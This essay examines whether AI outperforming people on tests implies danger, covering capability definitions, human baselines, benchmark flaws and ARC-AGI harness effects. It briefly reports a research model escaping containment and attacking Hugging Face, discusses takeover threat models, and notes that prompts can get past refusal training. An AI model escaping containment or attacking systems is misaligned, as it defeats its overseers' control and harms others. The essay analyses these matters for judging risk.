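# Comparing AI and human capabilities, and what the comparison says about danger

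## The argument from superior capability to danger, and the terms needed to judge it

The argument from superior capability to danger is that an artificial intelligence (AI) system does better than people at important tasks, or at thinking in general, and people are therefore in danger from it. Mathematicians made versions of it in the 1950s and 1960s, and in 2026 it appears in headlines and in the public remarks of people who run AI companies. The evidence for it is usually a test result, so judging the argument mostly means checking the assumptions needed to get from that result to a conclusion about harm.

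IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns AI Is Beating Humans at Key Tasks* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that AI is surpassing people at key tasks and that no one is prepared. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* likewise combines rapid progress, a comparison with people, and worried experts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further at a conference in Abu Dhabi late in 2026. According to Dir.bg's Bulgarian report, *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*, he said that within the year AI had gone from being mostly less clever than the best scientists to being mostly cleverer, and that people should keep control of the future.

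Altman's version doesn't specify which scientists, which tasks, or who judged the answers, and Dir.bg notes that he offered no concrete evidence. The closest available evidence comes from mathematics. OpenAI says that one of its systems solved a million-dollar prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and the company followed this with hundreds of papers on other problems. Mathematicians complained that OpenAI had made them its unpaid checkers. The proofs appear sound but may take years to work through. If they all hold up, an AI system can prove theorems that few or no people could, but that would leave open whether the system would also beat a chemist at planning an experiment, whether it has any goals, and what harm anybody could do with a theorem.

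Pachocki's warning came weeks after a research model broke out of its containment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is a different kind of evidence because it concerns what a system did when it had the chance. It would be worrying even if any competent human intruder could have done the same.

### Turing and Good

Alan Turing gave a short version of the argument in a 1951 talk. He expected that machines, once they could think, would soon outstrip people, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose people gave up their machines for fear of this. In this passage, Turing infers that the machines would take control because they would be cleverer, without discussing what goals the machines would have.

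In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

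Retellings tend to drop the condition. Gizmodo's quotation of the passage ends in an ellipsis just where the condition begins. Good did not predict doom, though he seems to when the condition is left out. His abstract opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1959 report he had already written that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. So Good, who made the runaway argument, treated a machine's aims as separate from its intelligence.

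Good's definition is also very demanding. It covers all intellectual activities, so a system that beats every mathematician but cannot run a laboratory does not meet it. People still invoke the mechanism he described. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts who think that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, with AI speeding up research and potentially creating a runaway loop. If this argument about how fast capability could grow is sound, comparisons made a year from now will be more lopsided than today's, but the question of AI's aims will be as unresolved as Good left it.

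### The argument in numbered steps

Written out with nothing skipped, the argument needs six premises.

1. The system outperforms people on some tasks.
2. It is therefore more capable than people in general.
3. It has goals, or will acquire them.
4. Those goals conflict with ours.
5. It can act on them.
6. People cannot stop it.

The conclusion that the system will get its way at people's expense follows only if all six are in place. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out a similar argument in three parts ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final). The first is that if people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed. The second is that if they are goal-directed, the outcomes they seek will probably be about as bad as an empty universe. The third is that if most such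 systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems could take control, either quickly or by accumulating resources. Superiority is the starting assumption here, and the three substantial claims still need support. Grace finds gaps in all three but allows that some of the gaps can probably be filled.

A comparison between a system and people bears directly on premise 1, provided that the testers chose and equipped the people fairly, which the next section discusses. It also bears on premise 2 if the tasks were varied enough. It provides almost no evidence about premises 3 and 4, because a high level of intelligence does not settle what a system will pursue. The one exception is a test that sets long tasks with obstacles. If a system keeps working around the obstacles, that is some evidence about its goal-directedness, the degree to which its behaviour is organised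 around bringing about an outcome as circumstances change, but it does not show a conflict with anyone. Premises 5 and 6 depend partly on skill, so the comparison is one of several kinds of evidence needed to judge them.

One of Grace's better examples shows how little a person's own intelligence can contribute to what they can do. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age and may struggle all day for a pot of water. Bob, an average American of this century, can order drinks from overseas. His advantage comes from other people's accumulated discoveries and from the banks, networks and markets through which he can call on them. Grace infers that we should not expect an AI system a little cleverer than a person to match what a society does. The Manhattan Project, for example, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

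This weakens the step from individual cleverness to premise 6, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another, which might leave them better placed than the simple picture implies. What they could do with these advantages would depend on the rights, jobs and permissions that people grant them. Grace also notes that people have tools, which affects the comparison. An AI agent that makes pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. Premise 6 is about people with the tools they will have when they try to stop something.

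A shorter argument does without most of this, because a person supplies the goal.

1. Someone wants to cause a particular harm.
2. The system gets that person further than the other means available would.
3. That person can get the use of it.
4. The defences in place do not stop them.

The system needs no goals or general superiority here, and it need not be better than experts. The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much more this person achieves with the system than without it. A system worse than every professional virologist might still greatly help a beginner, while one better than all of them might add little to a laboratory already full of virologists. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian digest of a WIRED article, cites two specialists who argue along these lines. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, worries that tools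 which help researchers plan experiments could also reduce the time and expertise that dangerous pathogens require. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expects AI to give cyber attackers a temporary advantage, lasting some years, because defenders need time to adapt. His prediction is a claim about premise 4, limited to that period.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a third specialist in the same article, has a concern that fits neither argument. She fears that operators will use AI models to help run nuclear systems, where an unreliable model could cause a catastrophic failure. This danger comes from a system being worse than its users believe, and an impressive score on some other task could make people more likely to install it. According to Mediafax, Khlaaf also objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. That objection is fair against anyone who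 supports premises 3 to 6 with test scores, but it does not show that those premises are false.

### Seven terms and a locksmith

A locksmith can burgle houses, but that doesn't mean he will, and most people don't worry about living near locksmiths. This example helps distinguish seven terms that people often confuse when discussing AI.

*Performance* is what a system did on a given occasion, under given conditions. For example, a locksmith opened a back door in four minutes, in daylight, with his own picks. *Capability* is what a system would reliably succeed at if someone directed it to do the task, or if it set out to do the task itself. The locksmith's capability might be that he could open nearly any front door in the street. This claim goes well beyond the description of his performance, and one failed attempt would not refute it.

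*Propensity* is how likely a system is to behave in a certain way when it is able to and has the chance. Suppose a locksmith is left alone with a customer's rings. Testing how quickly he picks locks won't show whether he would steal one.

*Autonomy* is how much a system does without a person deciding or approving the steps. *Access* is the tools, permissions, money, networks and people that a system can use. Access can make up for a lack of skill, as when a clumsy locksmith has the master key to a block of flats. Autonomy and access vary separately. An AI system that runs unsupervised for a week inside a sealed computer has a lot of autonomy but very little access. A system connected to a bank's payments has a lot of access, but it has little autonomy if a clerk must approve every action.

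*Power* is the ability to bring about outcomes against resistance, and it depends on resources and cooperation as well as skill. To burgle a whole street, the locksmith would also need a lorry, a buyer for the goods and neighbours who ignore the thefts. *Risk* is how likely a specified harm is and how bad it would be, given the defences in place. A home insurer prices risk by looking at the neighbourhood, the alarm and the contents, and gives little weight to the skill of the best locksmith in town.

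*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "capability evaluation" for tests of what a system can and cannot do. It separates these from real-world impact evaluations, which measure the effects of a system in use, typically by giving people the system's help and measuring the difference it makes. The two kinds of evaluation measure different things, so a capability result is not a weak version of an impact result.

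### When can a model do something?

Of the seven terms, capability looks the simplest but is the hardest to define. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old idea from the philosophy of human action and propose that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it tried. Their full definition is roughly that a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably across the test questions for X, the model succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at X.

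Harding and Sharadin bring in trying, rather than simply counting successes, because success alone doesn't show capability. In their example, Kevin sorts real Ming vases from forgeries and gets every one right. He may have seen these vases before, with their labels, or he might be sorting by wear, and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. In either case, his success doesn't show that he can spot a forgery. The same thing happens with language models. BERT, an early one, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, largely through shortcuts such as answering yes when the two shared enough words. When researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, its performance fell.

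A language model may have no intentions, so "trying" needs a meaning that does not presuppose them. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test. An output counts as directed at X if it changes when the tester changes something relevant to X, and stays the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. For example, if a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34 and is really adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to output 57 whatever the question also gets 23 + 34 right, but it will still output 57 when the numbers change, so the test does not count its correct answer as directed at addition.

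The two philosophers concede that the test has limits. It cannot distinguish between two abilities that would look identical in all circumstances. For some tasks, such as translation, nearly every change to the input is relevant. And nobody can say how much rewording it takes to rule out a memorised answer. The first limit matters least when judging danger, because a model whose code breaks into a hospital network does the same harm whether it understood networks or had only learned what such code looks like.

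The account explains refusals well. Developers use human ratings to train chat models to turn down harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries, not how well it does when it tries. They point out that the training alters the model rather little, that modest further training undoes it, and that suitably worded prompts get around it. A content filter acts later, blocking what the model has already produced. With a perfect filter, the product could not deliver the harmful output, but the model inside it could still produce it. A refusal is therefore evidence about propensity, or about the product, and anyone who treats it as evidence about capability will overestimate how safe the system is.

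In a hypothetical example, two models each get 100 software flaws to exploit. Model A refuses 60 times, makes 40 attempts and succeeds in 36. Model B attempts all 100 and succeeds in 50. B leads on total successes, 50 to 36, but A leads on success rate per attempt, 90% to 50%. A's rate may overstate its ability, because it may have attempted only the easy flaws, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries only a narrow range of questions. The remedy is to get A to attempt the rest through elicitation, the effort to bring out a system's best performance by prompting, tools or training.

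*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability differently, as a model's stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. Under this definition, a single failed item proves little, and so does the name of a test. The definition suits the paper's purpose of finding weaknesses that new training data could fix, but it is less suited to judging danger. A model that consistently refuses to write malicious code has a stable pattern of not writing it, which will look like inability unless the tests include prompts that get past the refusal.

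The conditional account also faces a hard case. If refusal training were so thorough that no prompt ever got a model to try to do X, most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin therefore add that the system must also have some action practically available to it by which it would do X. For a text model, availability depends on how probable the relevant outputs are. No current training is that thorough, so the case is hypothetical for now. But it does raise a practical question about any claim that a developer has removed an ability, which is who could restore it and what resources they would need.

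A single success isn't enough to show that a system has a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model, UNIFORM, that picks every word fragment at random. It has a minute chance of producing any text at all, including a correct proof, but nobody would say it can prove things. Beyond that, they let the threshold depend on the capability, and for something like hate speech a single instance may be too many. No fixed threshold would work, because the reliability needed also depends on the task and on what happens after a failure. A method that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, so 1% is enough if failures have no consequences and go unnoticed. But an operation of ten steps, each 90% reliable and all necessary, succeeds only 35% of the time, so a system that does very well on each step is still unreliable for an operation in which one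 failed step raises the alarm.

Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core mathematical function and treat everything around it (the wording of prompts, the way outputs are sampled, filters, tools) as background conditions, like the lighting in Kevin's room. They admit that this is a convention, and that a model with elaborate enough scaffolding is better described as a new system. Carro and colleagues turn the point into a rule that a capability claim should state which system and version it is about, and the operating context (settings, tools, means of access, and the budget of text or queries). Without these details, two people can contradict each other about what "the same" AI can do even though each is right about the version or context they have in mind.

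Identical conditions can make a comparison unfair, since a prompt that helps one system may hinder another. Harding and Sharadin would give each system the conditions under which it does best while still trying. By the same reasoning, the people in a comparison should also be tested under the conditions that suit them best. If the question is about a particular product, however, the test should vary only what its users can change, which may be no more than the wording of their requests. If it is about a model whose inner workings anyone can download and alter, the test may vary almost everything, and the capability to worry about is correspondingly larger.

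A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and once the best systems get nearly everything right, it no longer ranks them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that the transcripts of such tests still contain information about capability. In some domains, that information was in the models' reasoning and tool use, not in the messages they wrote. Two systems with the same top score may therefore differ in capability, and how far either exceeds human performance is unknown.

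### The order of the questions

The best way to judge a claim that AI outperforms people is to start with what the system did in the test, under which conditions, and which people it outperformed. If the speaker can't say, the claim gives no basis yet for a conclusion about danger. The next question is how far the result extends, and specifically whether it covers the abilities a particular harm would require. This is a narrower question than whether AI is "smarter than us". People tend to fill gaps in the evidence with comparisons to other stronger parties, such as humans among the animals, and these comparisons need checking before they count as evidence.

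Judging the argument also requires knowing who supplies the goal. If a person does, the argument needs evidence of uplift, and the system's own goals are not relevant. If the system is supposed to supply it, the argument needs evidence of propensity from how the system behaves when it has the chance, and more test scores can't replace that evidence. In both cases, the danger also depends on the system's autonomy (how many steps it takes without anyone's approval) and its access (which accounts, tools and permissions it has). It also depends on how soon defenders would notice and what AI tools they would have.

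The likelihood and size of the harm are worth estimating only after those questions have been answered. Taking the questions in this order saves effort, because the later ones are hard to answer without the earlier answers. But a "no" to one question rules out only one route to harm. A system with no goals of its own can still help a thief. Even a system too weak to help anyone can cause harm by failing in a control room.

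## Testing machines and people on the same tasks

A claim that an AI system has reached "human level" on a benchmark comes from comparing two scores. The benchmark's makers write a set of tasks with an answer key, find some people to attempt them, and publish a single score for those people, the human baseline. Developers then run their systems on the same benchmark. When a system matches the baseline, somebody announces human-level performance, and when it scores higher the word becomes "superhuman". Leaderboards list the baseline as though it were one more competitor. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found people in eighth place on SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language-understanding tasks, and in thirtieth place on SQuAD2.0, a reading test built from Wikipedia articles. (NLU is natural language understanding.)

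"Human level" means the level of whichever people a baseline's makers found, working under whatever conditions they set. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation to build a framework for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They used a checklist based on it to review 115 existing baselines, and concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure reliably how far people and models differ. Some "superhuman" claims may still be true, but a reader can't take the human number on trust. Scales that place people and systems together, and measures based on how long a task takes a skilled worker, also depend on which people were tested and under what conditions.

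### Which people, and how hard they tried

IBM tested its chess computer Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov and its Watson system against two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, so the public knew whom the machines had played. Researchers who built language benchmarks mostly tested crowdworkers, people paid small amounts for small online jobs, and often didn't report how many they tested or what those people knew.

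Declerck and colleagues went through the baselines behind the "superhuman" scores of that period. The systems are long obsolete, but the faults are easy to repeat. Word in Context, a SuperGLUE task, asks whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The annotators who set its baseline were not lexicographers and had no list of the word's possible senses, and they averaged 80%. Lexicographers with dictionaries would presumably have done better. (The best of the leading systems scored 77.7%, so people won this one anyway.)

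*The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) discusses a study in which researchers gave ChatGPT 195 patient questions that doctors had answered on Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22% of the doctors'. One doctor told someone from a family opposed to vaccines to see a general practitioner, who would "sort you out bro". Collins downloaded the answers and found that the doctors' averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211.

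ChatGPT beat the answers doctors type on a forum, which is weak evidence about how it would compare with the same doctors in person. But Collins doesn't dismiss the comparison. People who argue about replacing doctors tend to picture an ideal physician with an excellent bedside manner, while the doctors patients actually see vary a good deal. A weak baseline can be the right one if it reflects the help people would otherwise get.

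When a comparison is meant to support a claim about danger, the choice of people to test depends on the harm. Judging whether a system could help a beginner break into a company requires knowing how beginners do without it, while judging whether anyone could stop the system requires a comparison with professional defenders who have their usual tools. A baseline of crowdworkers doesn't help with either question.

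A human baseline also depends on how many people set it. Four annotators set the baseline for MultiRC, a reading task in SuperGLUE, and in a group of four, one person who scores 20 points below the rest lowers the average by five. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and some benchmark creators didn't report it. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay helps explain why the best system beat people by nearly five points on the $3.60 task. This is a plausible guess, but testing it would require running the same task at two rates of pay.

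Some choices raise the human baseline instead. Six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks used only workers who had done at least as well as the median in a trial round, so those baselines come from the better half of the crowd. Time limits lower the baseline again. Workers on the first version of SQuAD were paid $9 an hour and advised to finish five questions in two minutes. People also get tired. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that researchers can run an algorithm through as many trials as they like without worrying about fatigue.

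### Which tasks, and how answers become a score

On almost all the SuperGLUE tasks, AI systems took the full test while people took a sample of it. The sample was 300 of 1,400 items for Word in Context and 100 items for each of six other tasks. For one of these, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, that was 3% of the test.

People scored 89.0% on their 100 BoolQ questions, and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4% on the full set. A sample of 100 questions leaves a lot of room for chance. The usual margin of error for a proportion is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which for p = 0.89 and n = 100 is about 6 points either way. The same people might well have scored anything from 83% to 95% on the full test. The system's 3.4-point lead on a leaderboard is well inside that margin, so these two scores aren't enough to establish that it did better than people.

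The makers also have to turn several people's answers into one score. For Word in Context they averaged, but for most of the other tasks they took a majority vote, which can score much higher than the individual voters. If five people each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. Real people tend to get the same questions wrong, so a real vote gains less, but a human baseline of 94% may still come from a group whose members each score much lower. In the first version of SQuAD, the scoring method probably lowered the human score. Its makers checked one person's answer against other people's answers to the same question, so a sensible answer could lose marks for differing from theirs.

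Both scores also depend on the answer key. One MultiRC item is about what factors change the motion of a moving object. The key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so a reader who understands the passage will be marked wrong on one of them. A system can do better than that reader by picking up accidental patterns shared by the training and test items.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, measured how often people agree with benchmark answer keys. They took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks of social and commonsense judgement and had 117 people rate the answer options. The ratings agreed with the key 69.7% of the time on average. On a task about telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The key labels the remark "There's nothing wrong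 with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. A system that scored 95% on this task would beat people by 50 points, but this would show only that it agrees with the key more often than they do.

Ying and colleagues chose these benchmarks because the judgements are subjective, so the figures don't apply to mathematics or programming, where benchmarks have different faults. A programming benchmark, for example, usually grades submitted code by running automatic checks on it. If those checks wrongly reject correct solutions to 10 tasks out of 100, a flawless programmer scores 90%. A system that scores 95% must have passed at least five of the faulty checks, and one likely explanation is that its training data included those tasks or their solutions and it memorised them.

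### Performance and competence

Even with well-chosen people and sound tasks, a score records performance, while the claim based on it is usually about competence. Cognitive scientists use this term for the more lasting knowledge or ability that underlies performance, which a creature may not manage to show. It is close to capability as defined earlier. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines should adopt the distinction between performance and competence from those who study infants and animals.

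Babies' poor control of their hands can hide what they know about gravity. They drop their toys, but when psychologists show them a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, they stare at it for longer than at an object resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected it to fall. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made the vocal tract a much less convincing explanation for chimpanzees' failure to learn English.

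Firestone wants the same treatment for machines and describes several ways to provide it. One is to give the machine a human limitation. Researchers can alter a picture of a cat so slightly that people see no change, yet a vision system labels it a dog. When researchers required the alteration to work through a model of the human retina, the altered cats began to look like dogs to people too, which weakens the case that the system sees nothing like we do. Another way is to give people the machine's limitation. Some vision systems must choose from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain why they label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle". People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

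A fair comparison sometimes requires testing people and machines on different materials. In one experiment, people could recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy dropped sharply once the patch shrank below a critical size. The machines' accuracy declined gradually, and the experimenters concluded that machines recognise things in a fundamentally different way. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When other researchers chose patches by testing machines, the machines' accuracy dropped just as sharply. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, likewise warn that using people as the reference point can distort how researchers interpret a machine's results.

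The same problem affected a study by Lakretz and colleagues, which found that people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. Lampinen made up for this by adding a few examples to the models' prompts, and the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the two studies to argue that mismatched instructions, examples and motivation can distort a comparison.

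A system can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission declared his abilities genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

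BERT's word-matching shortcuts, described earlier, are the modern equivalent. Memorisation can exaggerate a model's ability even more. Declerck and colleagues cite a test of BART, another early language model, on a set of general questions called WebQuestions. BART correctly answered 76% of the questions it had seen in training, but fewer than 2% of those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. A comparison with people based on the 76% would not have held for new questions.

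Changing the questions can introduce new problems. Researchers reported in 2023 that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, matched or beat people at letter puzzles such as "abc becomes abd, so what does pqrs become?" Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis then gave people and several GPT models the same puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. The original team replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. Researchers can settle such a dispute by supplying the tool and seeing whether the gap closes, much as researchers gave Nim a language he could physically produce.

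### An average person and a panel

When AI and people are compared on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, much depends on how the human score is defined. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns one grid into the other. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which takes no specialist knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the yearly competition built around the benchmark, says that two people attempted the private tasks of the first version and scored 97% and 98%, and that at least one of them solved each task.

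*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of the second version of the ARC-AGI test, in which 407 people from many occupations worked alone at computers in a conference room. Each received between $115 and $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task solved. None of the characteristics recorded, including programming skill and experience with puzzles, clearly predicted how well someone did. The choice of participants therefore seems to matter less here than it would for tests of medicine or law.

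The human score depends on how it is calculated. Participants solved 62% of all the test grids they attempted, including those from tasks that the makers later dropped. For the final benchmark, Chollet and colleagues report 66% of attempted test grids, or 75% when they aggregate the results by task. They counted a task as attempted if someone viewed it for more than five seconds, so a participant who looked at it briefly and moved on was scored as failing. Each task in the final benchmark was solved by at least two people, so by that measure the human score is 100%.

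| Human score used for the comparison | Figure | A system that scores 70% is | A system that scores 85% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test grids, including dropped tasks | 62% | above | above |
| Test grids, after selection | 66% | above | above |
| Aggregated by task, after selection | 75% | below | above |
| Tasks that at least two people solved | 100% | below | below |

A system that scores 85% is therefore clearly above the average participant and below the panel, so a journalist could truthfully report either that it outperforms humans or that it falls short of them.

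The 100% covers only tasks that at least two people had solved, because the makers removed the rest. It shows that people can do the remaining tasks, but no single person may have solved them all. *ARCANA* (2026), a newer benchmark for reasoning by analogy, applied the same two-person rule to its 200 tasks but kept the ones that failed it. Of those 200 tasks, 96% passed, while the average participant scored 69%. On one of the tasks that failed, only one of the six people who tried it knew the relevant law of planetary motion.

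A panel solves many more tasks than its typical member, even when no member is exceptional. Suppose each person has a 66% chance of solving any given task, independently of the others. The chance that at least two people solve it is 95% in a panel of five and more than 99.9% in a panel of ten. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of the original puzzles, gave each one to about ten people online and found that 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. It interprets this as showing that human intelligence can in principle do what the puzzles require, which is a reasonable use of a panel. But if people get credit for the best of ten attempts, a fair comparison would also give the system ten attempts and the same way of recognising the right answer.

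Whether an AI's danger is better judged by comparing it with an individual or a panel depends on the opponent. A lone burglar or clerk is an individual, while a security department is more like a panel, because only one member needs to spot the intrusion, though that member must then convince the others.

A correct grid can also come from the wrong rule. Mitchell and her group gave people and three AI reasoning models a simpler set of grid puzzles and asked them to state the rule in words. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The other rules either didn't fit the examples or fitted them without capturing the intended idea. So two test-takers with the same score may do quite differently on the next puzzle.

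### What the harness contributes

A system's score depends on its set-up even more than a person's does. In late 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on the first ARC-AGI with a smaller computing budget and 88% with a much larger one. Chollet and colleagues put the cost at about $200 per task for the first run and $20,000 for the second. The later public version scored 53% at its medium setting. All three results were for models called "o3", but only the preview results passed the nominal human baseline. On ARC-AGI-2, the public version scored 3% in May 2025.

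That last figure is now out of date. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, tests how efficiently a system learns to deal with unfamiliar game-like environments. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for it from the same day. Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000, with the foundation's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, for about $19,000, with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

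Playing with the Standard harness is a little like playing a game while forgetting everything between moves except what you have written down. Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort turned off, 34 points higher than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

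OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published in July 2026, had already said that the official harness understated the abilities of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its scores should be higher, but ARC Prize's own two results for Astra support the basic point.

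Astra's 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies, because all of them can use the Standard harness, whereas Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as closed to rival developers. The 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do when its maker sets it up well. It is usually the right figure for judging danger, since anyone using the model seriously will want a good set-up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement quotes only the 99.9% and says that the model saturates the benchmark.

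Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol had used the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score.

ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. This is a much better sign of superiority than a percentage score alone, because it compares how quickly the two learned a game that was new to both. But the comparison is with the median player rather than the best, and it counts only moves, not the computation between them.

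### Exams

Professional exams are tempting benchmarks because they come with thousands of human results and a pass mark that the public respects. If a model outscores most doctors on a medical licensing exam, we can infer that it is a better doctor only if the exam accurately measures the more general ability it is supposed to measure, a property psychologists call construct validity.

An exam that is valid for people may not be valid for models. A medical exam samples some of a doctor's knowledge and leaves most of the job untested. This works because people who have that knowledge usually have the other skills the job requires. They spent years on wards, where they learned to notice a frightened patient or an implausible test result, and few of them could have passed by memorising past papers. The score predicts how well people will do the job because of how they acquired their knowledge,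 and models acquire theirs differently. Mitchell points out that benchmark questions may appear in a model's training data, and that even when they don't, the model may assemble an answer from similar questions without having the general skill. It would therefore be less surprising for a model that passed the exam to lack common sense than for a qualified doctor to lack it.

Suppose that human candidates who score above 80% on an exam go on to handle 90% of routine cases safely. Suppose also that three models all score above 90% on the same exam, but handle 50%, 70% and 90% of such cases safely in supervised trials. The exam is still a useful predictor for people, but it predicts almost nothing about how safely these models will work, and nobody could have discovered this from the exam results alone. The only remedy is to test models on the work itself, or to check across many models that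 exam scores track performance at work.

Mitchell quotes scholars who make a similar point about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They argue that solving its problems accurately doesn't show expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also takes adaptability and common sense. OpenAI's recent proofs are research mathematics, so if they hold up, they are far better evidence of ability in that field than any olympiad medal. The same caution applies to ARC-AGI-3, which Live Science reports is made up of closed, deterministic puzzles. ARC Prize itself says a perfect score on it wouldn't prove general intelligence.

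### When tests understate the machine

Many of these faults can also make a system look weaker than it is. Comparing it with a panel or a majority vote of people sets a higher standard than comparing it with one person. A faulty check can reject correct programs, and a bare prompt or a harness that loses earlier information can keep the system from performing as well as it could. Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that the language models of 2023 were superhuman, but they concede that without properly run comparisons they couldn't claim that people were still better either.

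Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers systematically misinterpret models' failures. When a model succeeds, critics ask whether it cheated, but when it fails, they tend to assume that it lacks the competence being tested. The two philosophers use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing competence. In one of their examples, researchers tested whether models are sensitive to grammar. Asking a model which of two sentences is better English often gave worse results than checking which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. The question added a second task, judging grammar, which many fluent speakers also find difficult.

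Too little computation has the same effect. An experimental model was asked what was too big when someone couldn't fit glow sticks into jars and had to buy larger ones. It favoured "jars" after a few internal steps but settled on "glow sticks" when given more. A tester who stopped early would have concluded that the model couldn't do this kind of reasoning.

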